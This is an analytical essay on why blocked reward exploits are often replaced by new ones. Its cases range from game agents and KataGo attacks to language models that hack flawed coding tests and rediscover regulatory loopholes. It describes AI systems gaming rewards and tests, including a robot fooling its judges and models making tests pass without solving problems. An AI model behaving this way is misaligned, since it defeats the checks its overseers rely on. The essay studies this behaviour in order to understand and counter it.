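The two exploits have little in common. One used a repeatable reward for damage, and the other used the connection between the training software and the game. SMAC would therefore be a better example of substitution than Road Runner if the order of events were certain. But Foerster says that the agents left the control area in "the first experiments," when the team was training without reward shaping (added rewards for intermediate steps such as damage). The two accounts are consistent if the patch removed the reward for damage, but Dharna and colleagues do not say what the patch was.

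The published benchmark continued to give rewards for regrown shields. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the environment, explains that SMAC scales its rewards so that a battle should yield at most 20 points, but that the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. The evidence that one exploit replaced the other is a single sentence by Dharna and colleagues, so the case is weaker than their summary suggests.

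### Hide-and-seek

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI documented their case more clearly. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls, and gave the hiders a head start. At first the playground had no edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever, so they always won because the seekers could never see them. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it.

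With the playground closed, the agents began to play as the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked the entrances to rooms with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Further training produced two exploits of the physics simulator. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

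The hiders had replaced one exploit with another that worked quite differently. They apparently pushed the ramps through the same boundary that had stopped them from running away. If so, the patch helped make the new exploit possible. The seekers' surfing did not replace an earlier exploit of their own, but it probably still depended on the patch, because nothing the seekers tried could have made much difference while the hiders won every game by running away.

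In hide-and-seek, the opposing team did much of the blocking. Seekers needed to surf because hiders had built forts and locked the ramps in place. An agent that gets around such obstacles is playing the game properly, and the training process could not distinguish using a ramp cleverly from exploiting a fault in the simulator.

### Patches with no reported successor

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new things. His program stored past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen was not close to any of them. The agent left the room where the game begins but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, which ended the repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

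He reports no second exploit. Dharna and colleagues consider a more ambitious fix, giving the agent a description of the scene instead of individual pixels. They warn that this might not solve the problem, because the agent could find something in the description that also never stops changing.

In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand on the judgments of people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The judges saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They say this addressed "this particular problem," and they report no other trick afterward.

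The judges preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever movements had produced those clips. Dharna and colleagues say that the robot learned to trick its evaluator, which accurately describes the result, but the robot did not need to know that anyone was watching.

In a third case, a team trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne, Switzerland. The agent kept the plasma stable, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use this method again. The team removed the agent's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new controller worked without them. This patch removed the means of the unwanted behavior, whereas the Road Runner Blocker had to recognize each dangerous action as it came up.

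Dharna and colleagues also describe two patches in searches that used language models to produce candidates:

- ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles, used one model to write puzzles and another to label the skills that each puzzle required. The writer began adding comments that claimed skills the code did not involve, and the labeler repeated the claims. The researchers then showed the labeler only the code.
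- Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Many of the prompts it kept had instead caused the scoring model to classify safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared answers, which proved harder to exploit.

Neither account mentions a later exploit, but as with the evolutionary cases, this is weak evidence that the patches worked permanently. Developers have little reason to keep looking for loopholes once a system works, and an anecdote naturally ends with the fix.

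### Attacks on KataGo

Research on the board game Go is different, because the researchers deliberately tried again after each fix. They targeted KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It can also search through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in "visits," roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

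In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It faced stronger versions as its results improved.

The first successful adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early. KataGo appeared to control most of the board, but the adversary had left stray stones in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, those stones stopped the territory from counting. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points.

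Wang and colleagues patched this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the patched version produced an adversary that won differently, by inducing KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated a win probability above 99 percent for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

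This is the clearest substitution in the Go research, because the patch completely closed the passing exploit and what the researchers call the cyclic attack does not involve passing. The cyclic attack also won 97.3 percent of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the weakness existed before the patch. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223.2 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), more than 100 times the 20.4 needed for the passing adversary. With less computing time, the researchers might have concluded that their patch had made KataGo safe.

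KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,154.9 GPU-days against the defended networks. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

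In this round the attacker used a slightly modified version of the old exploit. The defensive training had taught KataGo to handle the cyclic attacks it had seen, but not cyclic attacks in general. The 47 percent is therefore evidence that the patch was incomplete, not that the attacker had found a new exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found a new attack on a KataGo network from December 2023. To encourage exploration, they started with a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. After further training, it won 91 percent of games against KataGo playing with 512 visits, where they consider 64 enough for superhuman play. In this "gift attack," KataGo unnecessarily gives up two stones and needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group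 of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a marker for moves that the rule made illegal.

The gift attack was less effective when KataGo searched more. A retrained cyclic adversary also beat the same December 2023 network, so the gift attack, though clearly a different exploit, did not replace one that a patch had closed. The table lists the attacks by KataGo version.

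| Adversary's method | KataGo's defense | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature pass | None | No search | 99.9% |
| Cyclic attack | Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic attack | Training on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| Cyclic attack, retrained | Training on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Gift attack | Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
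| Cyclic attack, retrained again | Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic attack with a larger ring | Training on cyclic and gift positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

### Who was looking for the weakness

The Go researchers wanted to find weaknesses in KataGo, much as Lenat wanted to find loopholes in the wargame's rules. They chose the opponent, applied or waited for the patch, and decided to train again. When they wanted a different kind of attack, they chose a different starting point. Training only optimized the adversary to win more often. Its skill was very narrow, and amateurs who lose easily to KataGo could beat the adversary.

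Unlike the Road Runner agent, the adversary searched ahead before each move, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies, so it did compare alternatives within a single game. But it compared only sequences of Go moves. Nothing in its network or its search represented what KataGo's developers wanted, or the fact that they had tried to stop an earlier attack. It was therefore the researchers who set out to find another exploit after each patch. An observer who saw only the games, with a new method of winning after each repair, could easily attribute that aim to the adversary.

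The adversary also broke no rules and did what its trainers wanted. Its wins are exploits only to KataGo's developers, who wanted a program that plays well against everyone. In Road Runner and hide-and-seek, by contrast, the trainers were trying to prevent the behavior they got.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also ran the cycle of patches and replacement exploits nine times. Each time, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round of defensive training, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.

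KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. The next adversary could usually beat the new KataGo, and the last one won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries captured a ring of stones, but the rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. To a human, these differences are subtle and don't make the attack harder to stop, but KataGo's defense against one variation did not reliably work against others.

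Unlike the anecdotes, this experiment has a record of every round. Three of the nine adversaries, those from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary could beat all the earlier versions, so Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries had become stuck during training. Anyone who had stopped after one of those three rounds might have reported that the patch had worked. The experiment does not give a rate for exploit substitution, since the adversaries kept finding variations of a single exploit, but it suggests that some of the patches with no reported successor exploit would have failed if someone had kept searching.

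Other defenses had mixed results. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the final KataGo from the nine rounds, with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train that KataGo. The adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the cyclic weakness came from KataGo's design. A retrained cyclic adversary won 78 percent of its games against the new program at 65,536 visits.

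In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the program's training. The cyclic adversary with the larger ring still won most of its games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. They also suggest training against many different opponents and using defenses that keep updating while an adversary is learning. Their tests of KataGo's regular training end with the May 2024 network, so they don't show whether later training has stopped the cyclic attack from working.

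## Why search without intent replaces a blocked exploit

Krcah's breeding program, the Road Runner agent and the KataGo adversary worked quite differently, but the patches did not change how they searched. Each kept trying variants and favoring those that scored well, which is enough to replace a blocked exploit with another.

### What a patch changes

Suppose every behavior a system could produce has a score, and several separate groups of behaviors score well. One group does what the designer wanted, and the others are exploits. Search starts from some behavior, often a random one, and moves toward higher scores until it reaches one of these groups and stops improving. Usually this is the group easiest to reach from the starting point.

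A patch lowers the score of one group or makes its behaviors impossible. The other groups keep their scores, and the search still chooses among candidates by the same rule. When the search runs again, candidates from the blocked group score poorly, so it continues until it reaches another group. If that group is also an exploit, the result is exploit substitution.

The search needs no record of the patch, the old exploit or the designer. If Krcah had started with his second scoring formula, the program would have run the same way and could have produced the same somersaulting poles without producing towers first.

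Exploits are often among the easier solutions for a search to reach because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, exploiting a loophole in a score is often functionally simpler than doing the intended task. A creature can become tall by gaining a few blocks, but jumping requires a body and a controller that work together.

### A model with numbers

We can use a small model to estimate how often this should happen. Suppose a task has four high-scoring solutions: exploits A, B and C, and an honest solution that does what the designer wanted. The search tries candidates at random and stops at the first of the four it finds. Of every thousand candidates, on average 8 are A, 3 are B, 1 is C and 2 are the honest solution.

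The chance that the search finds a particular solution first is that solution's rate divided by the total rate of all solutions still available. At the start the total is 14, and the exploits make up 12 of that. The table gives the chances as the designer blocks the exploits in order.

| Exploits blocked | Total rate remaining | Chance that the next solution is an exploit | Average candidates until a solution |
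|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12/14, or 86% | 71 |
| A | 6 | 4/6, or 67% | 167 |
| A and B | 3 | 1/3, or 33% | 333 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0 | 500 |

A designer who patches whatever appears will not always meet the exploits in this order. The chance of seeing at least two exploits in a row is the sum over the three that could come first:

(8/14 × 4/6) + (3/14 × 9/11) + (1/14 × 11/13) ≈ 0.62

About one designer in seven gets the solution they wanted immediately. Of those who encounter an exploit and patch it, 72 percent encounter another. About 26 percent of all designers go through all three exploits before they get the solution they wanted. These percentages depend on invented rates, so they don't estimate the baseline. But they show that substitution can be the usual result of a patch even when nothing in the system intends it.

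The wait also grows with each patch, because the designer tends to remove the easiest exploits first. In the model, the waits are only a few times longer, but KataGo's attackers needed more than a hundred times as much compute for their second exploit as for their first.

Researchers rarely know the real rates. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, came close by counting the candidate repairs available to SPR and Prophet, two software repair programs that, like GenProg, check each candidate against a set of tests. They examined 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. For most of these programs, wrong repairs that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. The exception was PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any of the others, and where wrong repairs were only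 tens of times as common.

Suppose the model has a hundred wrong repairs and one correct repair, all equally easy to find. Each wrong repair has an even chance of appearing before the correct one, so a designer who ruled them out one by one would need 50 patches on average. Better tests that left only ten wrong repairs would reduce the average to five.

The order in which a search tries candidates also affects how easily it reaches a solution. SPR orders repairs by hand-written rules, and Prophet orders them by patterns learned from successful human repairs. For 19 of the defects, both systems' standard search included a correct repair. The first repair to pass all the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet, even though wrong repairs were far more common. GenProg, whose search Long and Rinard describe as no better than random, correctly repaired only one of the 69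 defects.

### Restarting and resuming

The model assumes constant rates, so every candidate has the same chance of success as the one before. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, give some support for this. They simulated populations whose genomes determine a form, such as RNA sequences that fold into different shapes. The time until a new form appeared was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations produced it. A common form could take over the population before mutation produced a much fitter but rarer one.

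The time to find a particular neighboring genome in their model also varies greatly, with a standard deviation as large as the average, so one quick or slow replacement is weak evidence of the underlying rate. A paper on Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, simple branching figures that evolve on a computer, concludes in its title that *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. It describes a bias toward simple forms in several biological systems. If exploits show a similar bias, simple ones should usually come first.

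Real searches often continue after they find a good solution, and they may abandon an honest solution for an exploit that scores higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes earlier reinforcement-learning experiments in which performance on the real goal rose with the score, then suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising. The model leaves this out. It also assumes that a patch never creates a new exploit, although the wargame's rule changes did.

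The last assumption is that the search starts afresh after each patch, as it often does in practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on mathematicians and other users of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs using mutations from a language model. An automated critic checked their objectives for known kinds of exploit before each run, but new exploits were still common. Users often started an exploratory run, watched how it developed and restarted a modified version.

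If the search instead resumes from the old population, the rates change, because that population is full of candidates that use A and their offspring are mostly close variants of A. If B is a close variant and its rate rises from 3 to 12, the chance that another exploit follows A rises from 67 to 87 percent, and the average wait falls from 167 candidates to 67. If the honest solution is the close variant instead, and its rate rises from 2 to 12 while B's stays at 3, the chance of another exploit is only 25 percent.

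An old population may also contain B already. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, a population with many mutations spread out over different genomes, and common alternative forms usually appeared within a generation or two. If a patch removed A from such a population, B would become dominant almost at once, with very little further searching. A population in which every member has the same genome has no such variants. It can search only genomes close to that one until it drifts elsewhere, which may take a long time.

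In reinforcement learning, resuming means continuing to train the old policy. A policy that has settled on one exploit may try little else, which slows the discovery of a replacement. But it also keeps the skills it learned, which makes exploits that use those skills easier to find. Those retained skills probably helped the Road Runner agent, which had already learned to get itself killed at a useful moment and only had to find a part of the screen where the Blocker would fail.

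### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researchers have long expected patches to fail in this way. Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, calls the problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Its article of that name imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI begins by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for this, and it considers cocaine. After they penalize every drug it might administer, it plans to build a machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements for it.

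In Arbital's notation, the AI's preferences in round *i* are U_i, and its best available option is X_i, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, giving new preferences U_(i+1), and the AI's behavior seems acceptable again. Later its options expand, and the best of them is X_(i+1), which is very similar to X_i but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

The similarity arises because whatever made X_i score well is probably also true of very similar options, and the penalty covers only some of them. The rate model does not require the next exploit to be similar, and Krcah's and Ofria's second exploits worked quite differently from their first. But when search resumes from an old population, the nearest exploit is often the first one it reaches, and the two accounts predict much the same thing.

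Long and Rinard provide evidence about the other part of Arbital's story, in which the options expand. When they let SPR and Prophet consider more kinds of repair, the options included correct repairs for more defects. But the programs often found fewer correct repairs, partly because testing took longer and partly because more wrong repairs passed the tests before a correct one was tried.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The first is that the AI is a consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions for their results, or "is conducting some other search" that may find a similar option when its first is blocked. The second is a domain too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant alternatives. Tic-tac-toe would not qualify, because a programmer who forbids the center square can check every other square. The third is that the designers cannot specify exactly what they value.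 Chess would not meet this condition, because winning is exactly defined and programmers do not need endless patches to define good play.

Krcah's experiments met all three conditions. They involved a search, too many possible bodies and movements to list, and a score that only approximated jumping. The argument applies to any search and doesn't require intent, although Arbital's example of a planning agent makes it easy to remember as a prediction about cunning machines.

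Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the argument's importance in a comment on the Arbital article. He thought nobody reasonable would build a system to maximize one thing with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because the approach looked doomed for many reasons. The article's author replied that the problem arises in rich domains where designers can't write down their values precisely, and that it comes from consequentialism "and/or bounded maximizing" (choosing the best option found with limited effort). Christiano may be right about very advanced systems, but designers of current systems do patch repeatedly, even when they know the patches are incomplete.

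In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Arbital's story. They took 32 real regulations that governments or companies had amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, and turned each set of rules into a simulated environment. A language model wrote strategies, and a second model worked out each strategy's consequences and scored it. The researchers trained the first model with reinforcement learning to get higher scores, without asking it to look for loopholes. After each round, they wrote a plain-language patch for every successful loophole and added it to the model's instructions, and any strategy that violated a patch received no reward.

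The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes. In five environments, the researchers continued for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later strategies often used the same underlying mechanism as earlier ones but complied more closely with the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

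The model could read the patches, so this was not plain search, but training seems to have helped more than reading them did. Without training, the same model with the same growing list of patches found only 43 percent of the historical loopholes. The untrained model found 54 percent when the researchers sampled a large number of strategies from it and showed it no new patches. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes in its original training data, so the percentages do not measure how easily a search starting from nothing would find them.

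### Learning from the patches

One proposed reply is to have the system learn from patches as well as obey them. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. After a few such rules, the robot could infer from what they have in common that it should not break any vases. If this worked well enough, a modest number of patches could cover many cases that nobody had listed.

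A list of patches is consistent with more than one lesson. The robot might learn not to break vases, or not to break them where the owner will notice. Learning helps if the intended lesson is the simplest one that fits, but it may make matters worse if an unintended lesson is simpler. Arbital doubts that examples would be enough in general, because a short phrase like "nothing harmful" stands for a very complicated set of distinctions that matter to people.

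Plain search cannot infer what a designer wants from the solutions he rejects. Krcah's program received only a score, so it could not have inferred from the rejected towers that he disliked tall bodies. A language model, which reads instructions, could at least try to make that inference.

### Patches that close a whole class

A patch works when it removes every exploit that the search could reach before the intended solution. Blocking one exploit at a time rarely achieves this, so successful patches usually block a whole class of exploits. For example, Ofria's lineage check stopped any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors, regardless of how it had passed the earlier tests.

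To patch an exploit, Dharna and colleagues recommend revising the reward if the reward is flawed, and fixing bugs or adding constraints if the environment is at fault. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task. Raising the penalties is a weaker measure. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical loopholes.

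Exploits created by reward shaping have a patch that is proven to work. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

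Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. With the bonus, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can step back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time. Banning circles of a certain size would leave other loops that earn just as much.

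Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, closed all the loops at once. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For an action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the added reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 with each position. A step forward earns the same bonus of 3 as before, but a step back now loses 3. The bonuses on any route that returns to its starting point add up to zero, whatever its shape.

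The reasoning also works with discounting. The first bonus on a route is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second is discounted by γ, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Over a long route only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot choose, so the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy without them is still the best with them.

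Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward not based on a potential can make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward or the designer knows more about the environment. The StarCraft agents' reward for damage was unsafe in this way because they lost no points when a shield recovered. With a potential based on the enemy's remaining health and shields, they would have lost the points they had earned for damaging that shield.

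The guarantee covers only the added rewards. Shaping preserves any flaw in the original reward, so it would not have helped with Road Runner, where the fault was in the game's own score. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these bonuses have the same effect on learning as different initial estimates of each action's value. In the rate model, they can change how quickly the agent finds each solution but not which solutions score best.

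Arbital suggests the more drastic measure of letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, instead of any kind that isn't on a blacklist. Designers then don't have to foresee every exploit, but the AI can't use good strategies that nobody thought to approve.

### Whether any score is safe

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be sure that raising a score will never make the real outcome worse. They compare a true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward the system actually receives. If J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

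J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search that tends toward higher proxy reward, and they assume nothing about the path the search takes. Their results therefore apply to plain search as much as to a planner.

They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 point against 2). If the designer patches the proxy to reward the bedroom as well, the robot may still neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its proxy score by switching to a set of rooms worth less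 to the owner.

That result depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If the robot can also act at random, the patched proxy again reverses the true ranking of some policies. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns a reward of 0.5 under both the patched proxy and the true reward function, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward function.

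Skalse and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the simplest version of the proof, two rewards never disagree, so one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. An agent can flip a biased coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst. For any third policy, some bias matches its true reward and some bias matches its proxy reward. If these biases differed, a coin with a bias between them would beat the third policy under one reward and lose to it under the other. The two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

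"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent has only a finite set of policies. If the policies are unrestricted, every patched score still misranks some behavior, unless it matches the true ranking exactly or rewards everything equally. Restricting the policies can therefore prevent hacking when patching the score is not enough.

A search may not find another exploit. Skalse and colleagues warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking," and they cite a study in which hacking occurred with five of nine proxy rewards. Their definition of hackability also includes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. For example, a proxy for washing dishes gives no points for solving climate change, but this is harmless because nobody expects a dishwashing robot to solve it.

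*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive for this reason. It instead uses a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method succeeds by this standard, producing a reward that is not hackable relative to the reference policy. Maximizing the repaired reward therefore can't lead to a worse result than the reference policy, but it can still produce exploits that do better.

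### What plain search predicts

After a patch, plain search should need many trials to find a replacement exploit, usually more than it needed to find the first. The main exception is a population or policy that already produced the second exploit some of the time, which can switch to it almost immediately. The number of candidates, games or training steps is a better measure of the search than elapsed time, because a fast computer can get through millions overnight.

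Plain search should also not anticipate the block. Before the patch, keeping a second exploit in reserve or hiding the first would not raise the score, so selection by score does not favor either. Even Ofria's organisms changed only after his test was in place. A search that has been through many similar patches can acquire habits that look like foresight, so the prediction is clearest for a kind of patch the system has never encountered.

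Plain search should settle on an exploit and an honest solution equally often if they score equally well and are equally easy to reach. This would happen in fresh searches if B and the honest solution each had a rate of 2, for example. In many real cases, search settles on exploits first because they are easier to find or score higher. If it settled on them more often than those two factors predict, the excess would need another explanation.

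Researchers can seldom count the solutions as Long and Rinard did, but they can estimate how easy each one is to reach by running the search many times before any patch. At the model's rates, the search would find B first in 3 runs out of 14 and the honest solution first in 2. After the designer blocks A, fresh searches should find both more often, but still in the ratio of 3 to 2. If the ratio rose well above that, something other than the loss of A would have to explain it.

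## Where the switch happens in language-model agents

A language-model agent can replace a blocked exploit during training or within a single attempt at a task. In a training-time switch, further training changes the network so that another exploit becomes more common. In an in-run switch, the agent finds that one method has failed and tries a different one, while the network stays the same.

In the older cases, the switch happened during training, if training includes further generations of evolution. None of Krcah's creatures changed its method during a jump, and the Road Runner agent needed millions more frames of training before it regularly died in a place the Blocker missed. The closest older case to a switch within a run is the six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues prepared for damage. Evolution had produced its gaits in advance, and the damaged robot only needed to find one that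 still worked.

A language-model agent has more freedom than that robot because everything it reads and writes during an attempt stays in its context, the text the model takes as input at each step. It can run a command, read the error message and write a new command in response. The baseline from plain search therefore applies most directly to training-time switches. For an in-run switch, the older cases may explain where the agent's stock of exploits came from, but they don't explain why it chose a particular one after a failure.

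### One model copied into several branches

In the experiment that most closely matches the older cases, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 problems from programming contests. The reward was the fraction of tests that a solution passed, but the tests were incomplete and the software that ran them had three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, exit before the tests had properly run, or alter the configuration of the test software. The model saw only the problem statements, not the tests or a list of the weaknesses.

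Beigi and colleagues used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the solutions worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around step 100 of training, then fell to 12 percent. Hacking became frequent around step 164, when its rate rose above 25 percent and stayed there. The rate eventually leveled off near 65 percent.

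At about step 180, when 40 percent of solutions were hacks, the researchers made six copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. Three copies trained with patches for two of the three weaknesses, so only one family of exploits still earned reward. A seventh branch received a correct reward for a while and then the original flawed one. The researchers didn't tell the model about any of the changes. The table gives the results for all but one branch.

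| Reward after copying | Hacking afterward |
|---|---|
| Only the equality exploit still pays | 61% of solutions use it after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration exploit still pays | 54% of solutions use it after 60 steps |
| Only the early-exit exploit still pays | 49% of solutions use it after 60 steps |
| Correct reward, from the complete tests | Falls from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% |
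| Correct reward for 80 steps, then the flawed reward again | Returns to 25% within 22 steps |
| Random reward | 4% to 7% |

In each of the first three branches, the exploit that still earned reward made up 85 to 91 percent of all hacks. This switch after a block happened during training. The remaining hacks presumably got past the flawed tests in some other way, since a hack by definition passes them.

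The patches did not reduce hacking overall. In every patched branch, the one surviving exploit was more common after 60 steps than all three combined had been at the time of copying. That increase was probably not a response to the patches, because hacking was already rising to 65 percent.

As in Road Runner, the patches affected the network only through the reward, so the model did not need to notice them.

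Unlike in Krcah's experiment and the attacks on KataGo, the model had very likely learned the surviving exploit before the patch, because it had already trained for 180 steps with all three weaknesses open. Beigi and colleagues don't say how common each exploit was when they copied the model, so this is an inference, but the speed of the change supports it. A single exploit spread to about half of all solutions within 60 steps, whereas hacking of any kind had taken 164 steps to become frequent. KataGo's attackers had to discover their second exploit, which took far more computation than the first.

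The result therefore shows that training can quickly move a model from one familiar exploit to another. It is much weaker evidence of how often training finds a new one. The best place to look for new exploits is the branch missing from the table, because it had patches for all three weaknesses. Beigi and colleagues describe no fourth kind of exploit there.

Under the correct reward, hacking almost disappeared, but the model could still do it. When the flawed reward came back after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again more than seven times as fast as it had the first time. A designer who stopped watching before then would have concluded that the patch had worked. A skill that survived those 80 steps of training would produce the same fast return whether or not the model had been deliberately waiting for a chance to hack.

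### A general skill at exploiting tests

Beigi and colleagues think the model had learned something more general than three tricks. They call it proxy reward internalization, where the proxy is the flawed reward. To measure it, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

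This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking became frequent, and it stood at 0.74 when the researchers copied the model. It hardly changed in the branches with the correct reward and with all three patches, ending at 0.71 and 0.73. Only random rewards lowered it much, to about 0.15 within 70 steps. The small drop under the correct reward fits the quick return of hacking, since that reward had changed what the model did much more than what it could explain.

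In the branches with two patches, the model's explanations of the surviving exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began using that exploit more. The model may have known the exploit only partly when the patches arrived and learned the rest afterward, so these branches don't completely separate moving to a familiar exploit from discovering one.

For each of the three questions, the researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated good answers from poor ones. On families of exploits that the researchers had not used to find them, these directions still ranked a good answer above a poor one more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers removed all three directions from the activations, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61 to 59 percent.

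If the skill is shared across exploits, the baseline from the older cases needs some adjustment. Krcah's second search apparently started afresh, so the tall creatures from the first search could not make the somersault easier to find. A language model that has learned how tests generally go wrong could find a replacement sooner than plain search would, even if it isn't trying to get around a patch. Eurisko's general heuristics gave it a similar advantage in its second tournament.

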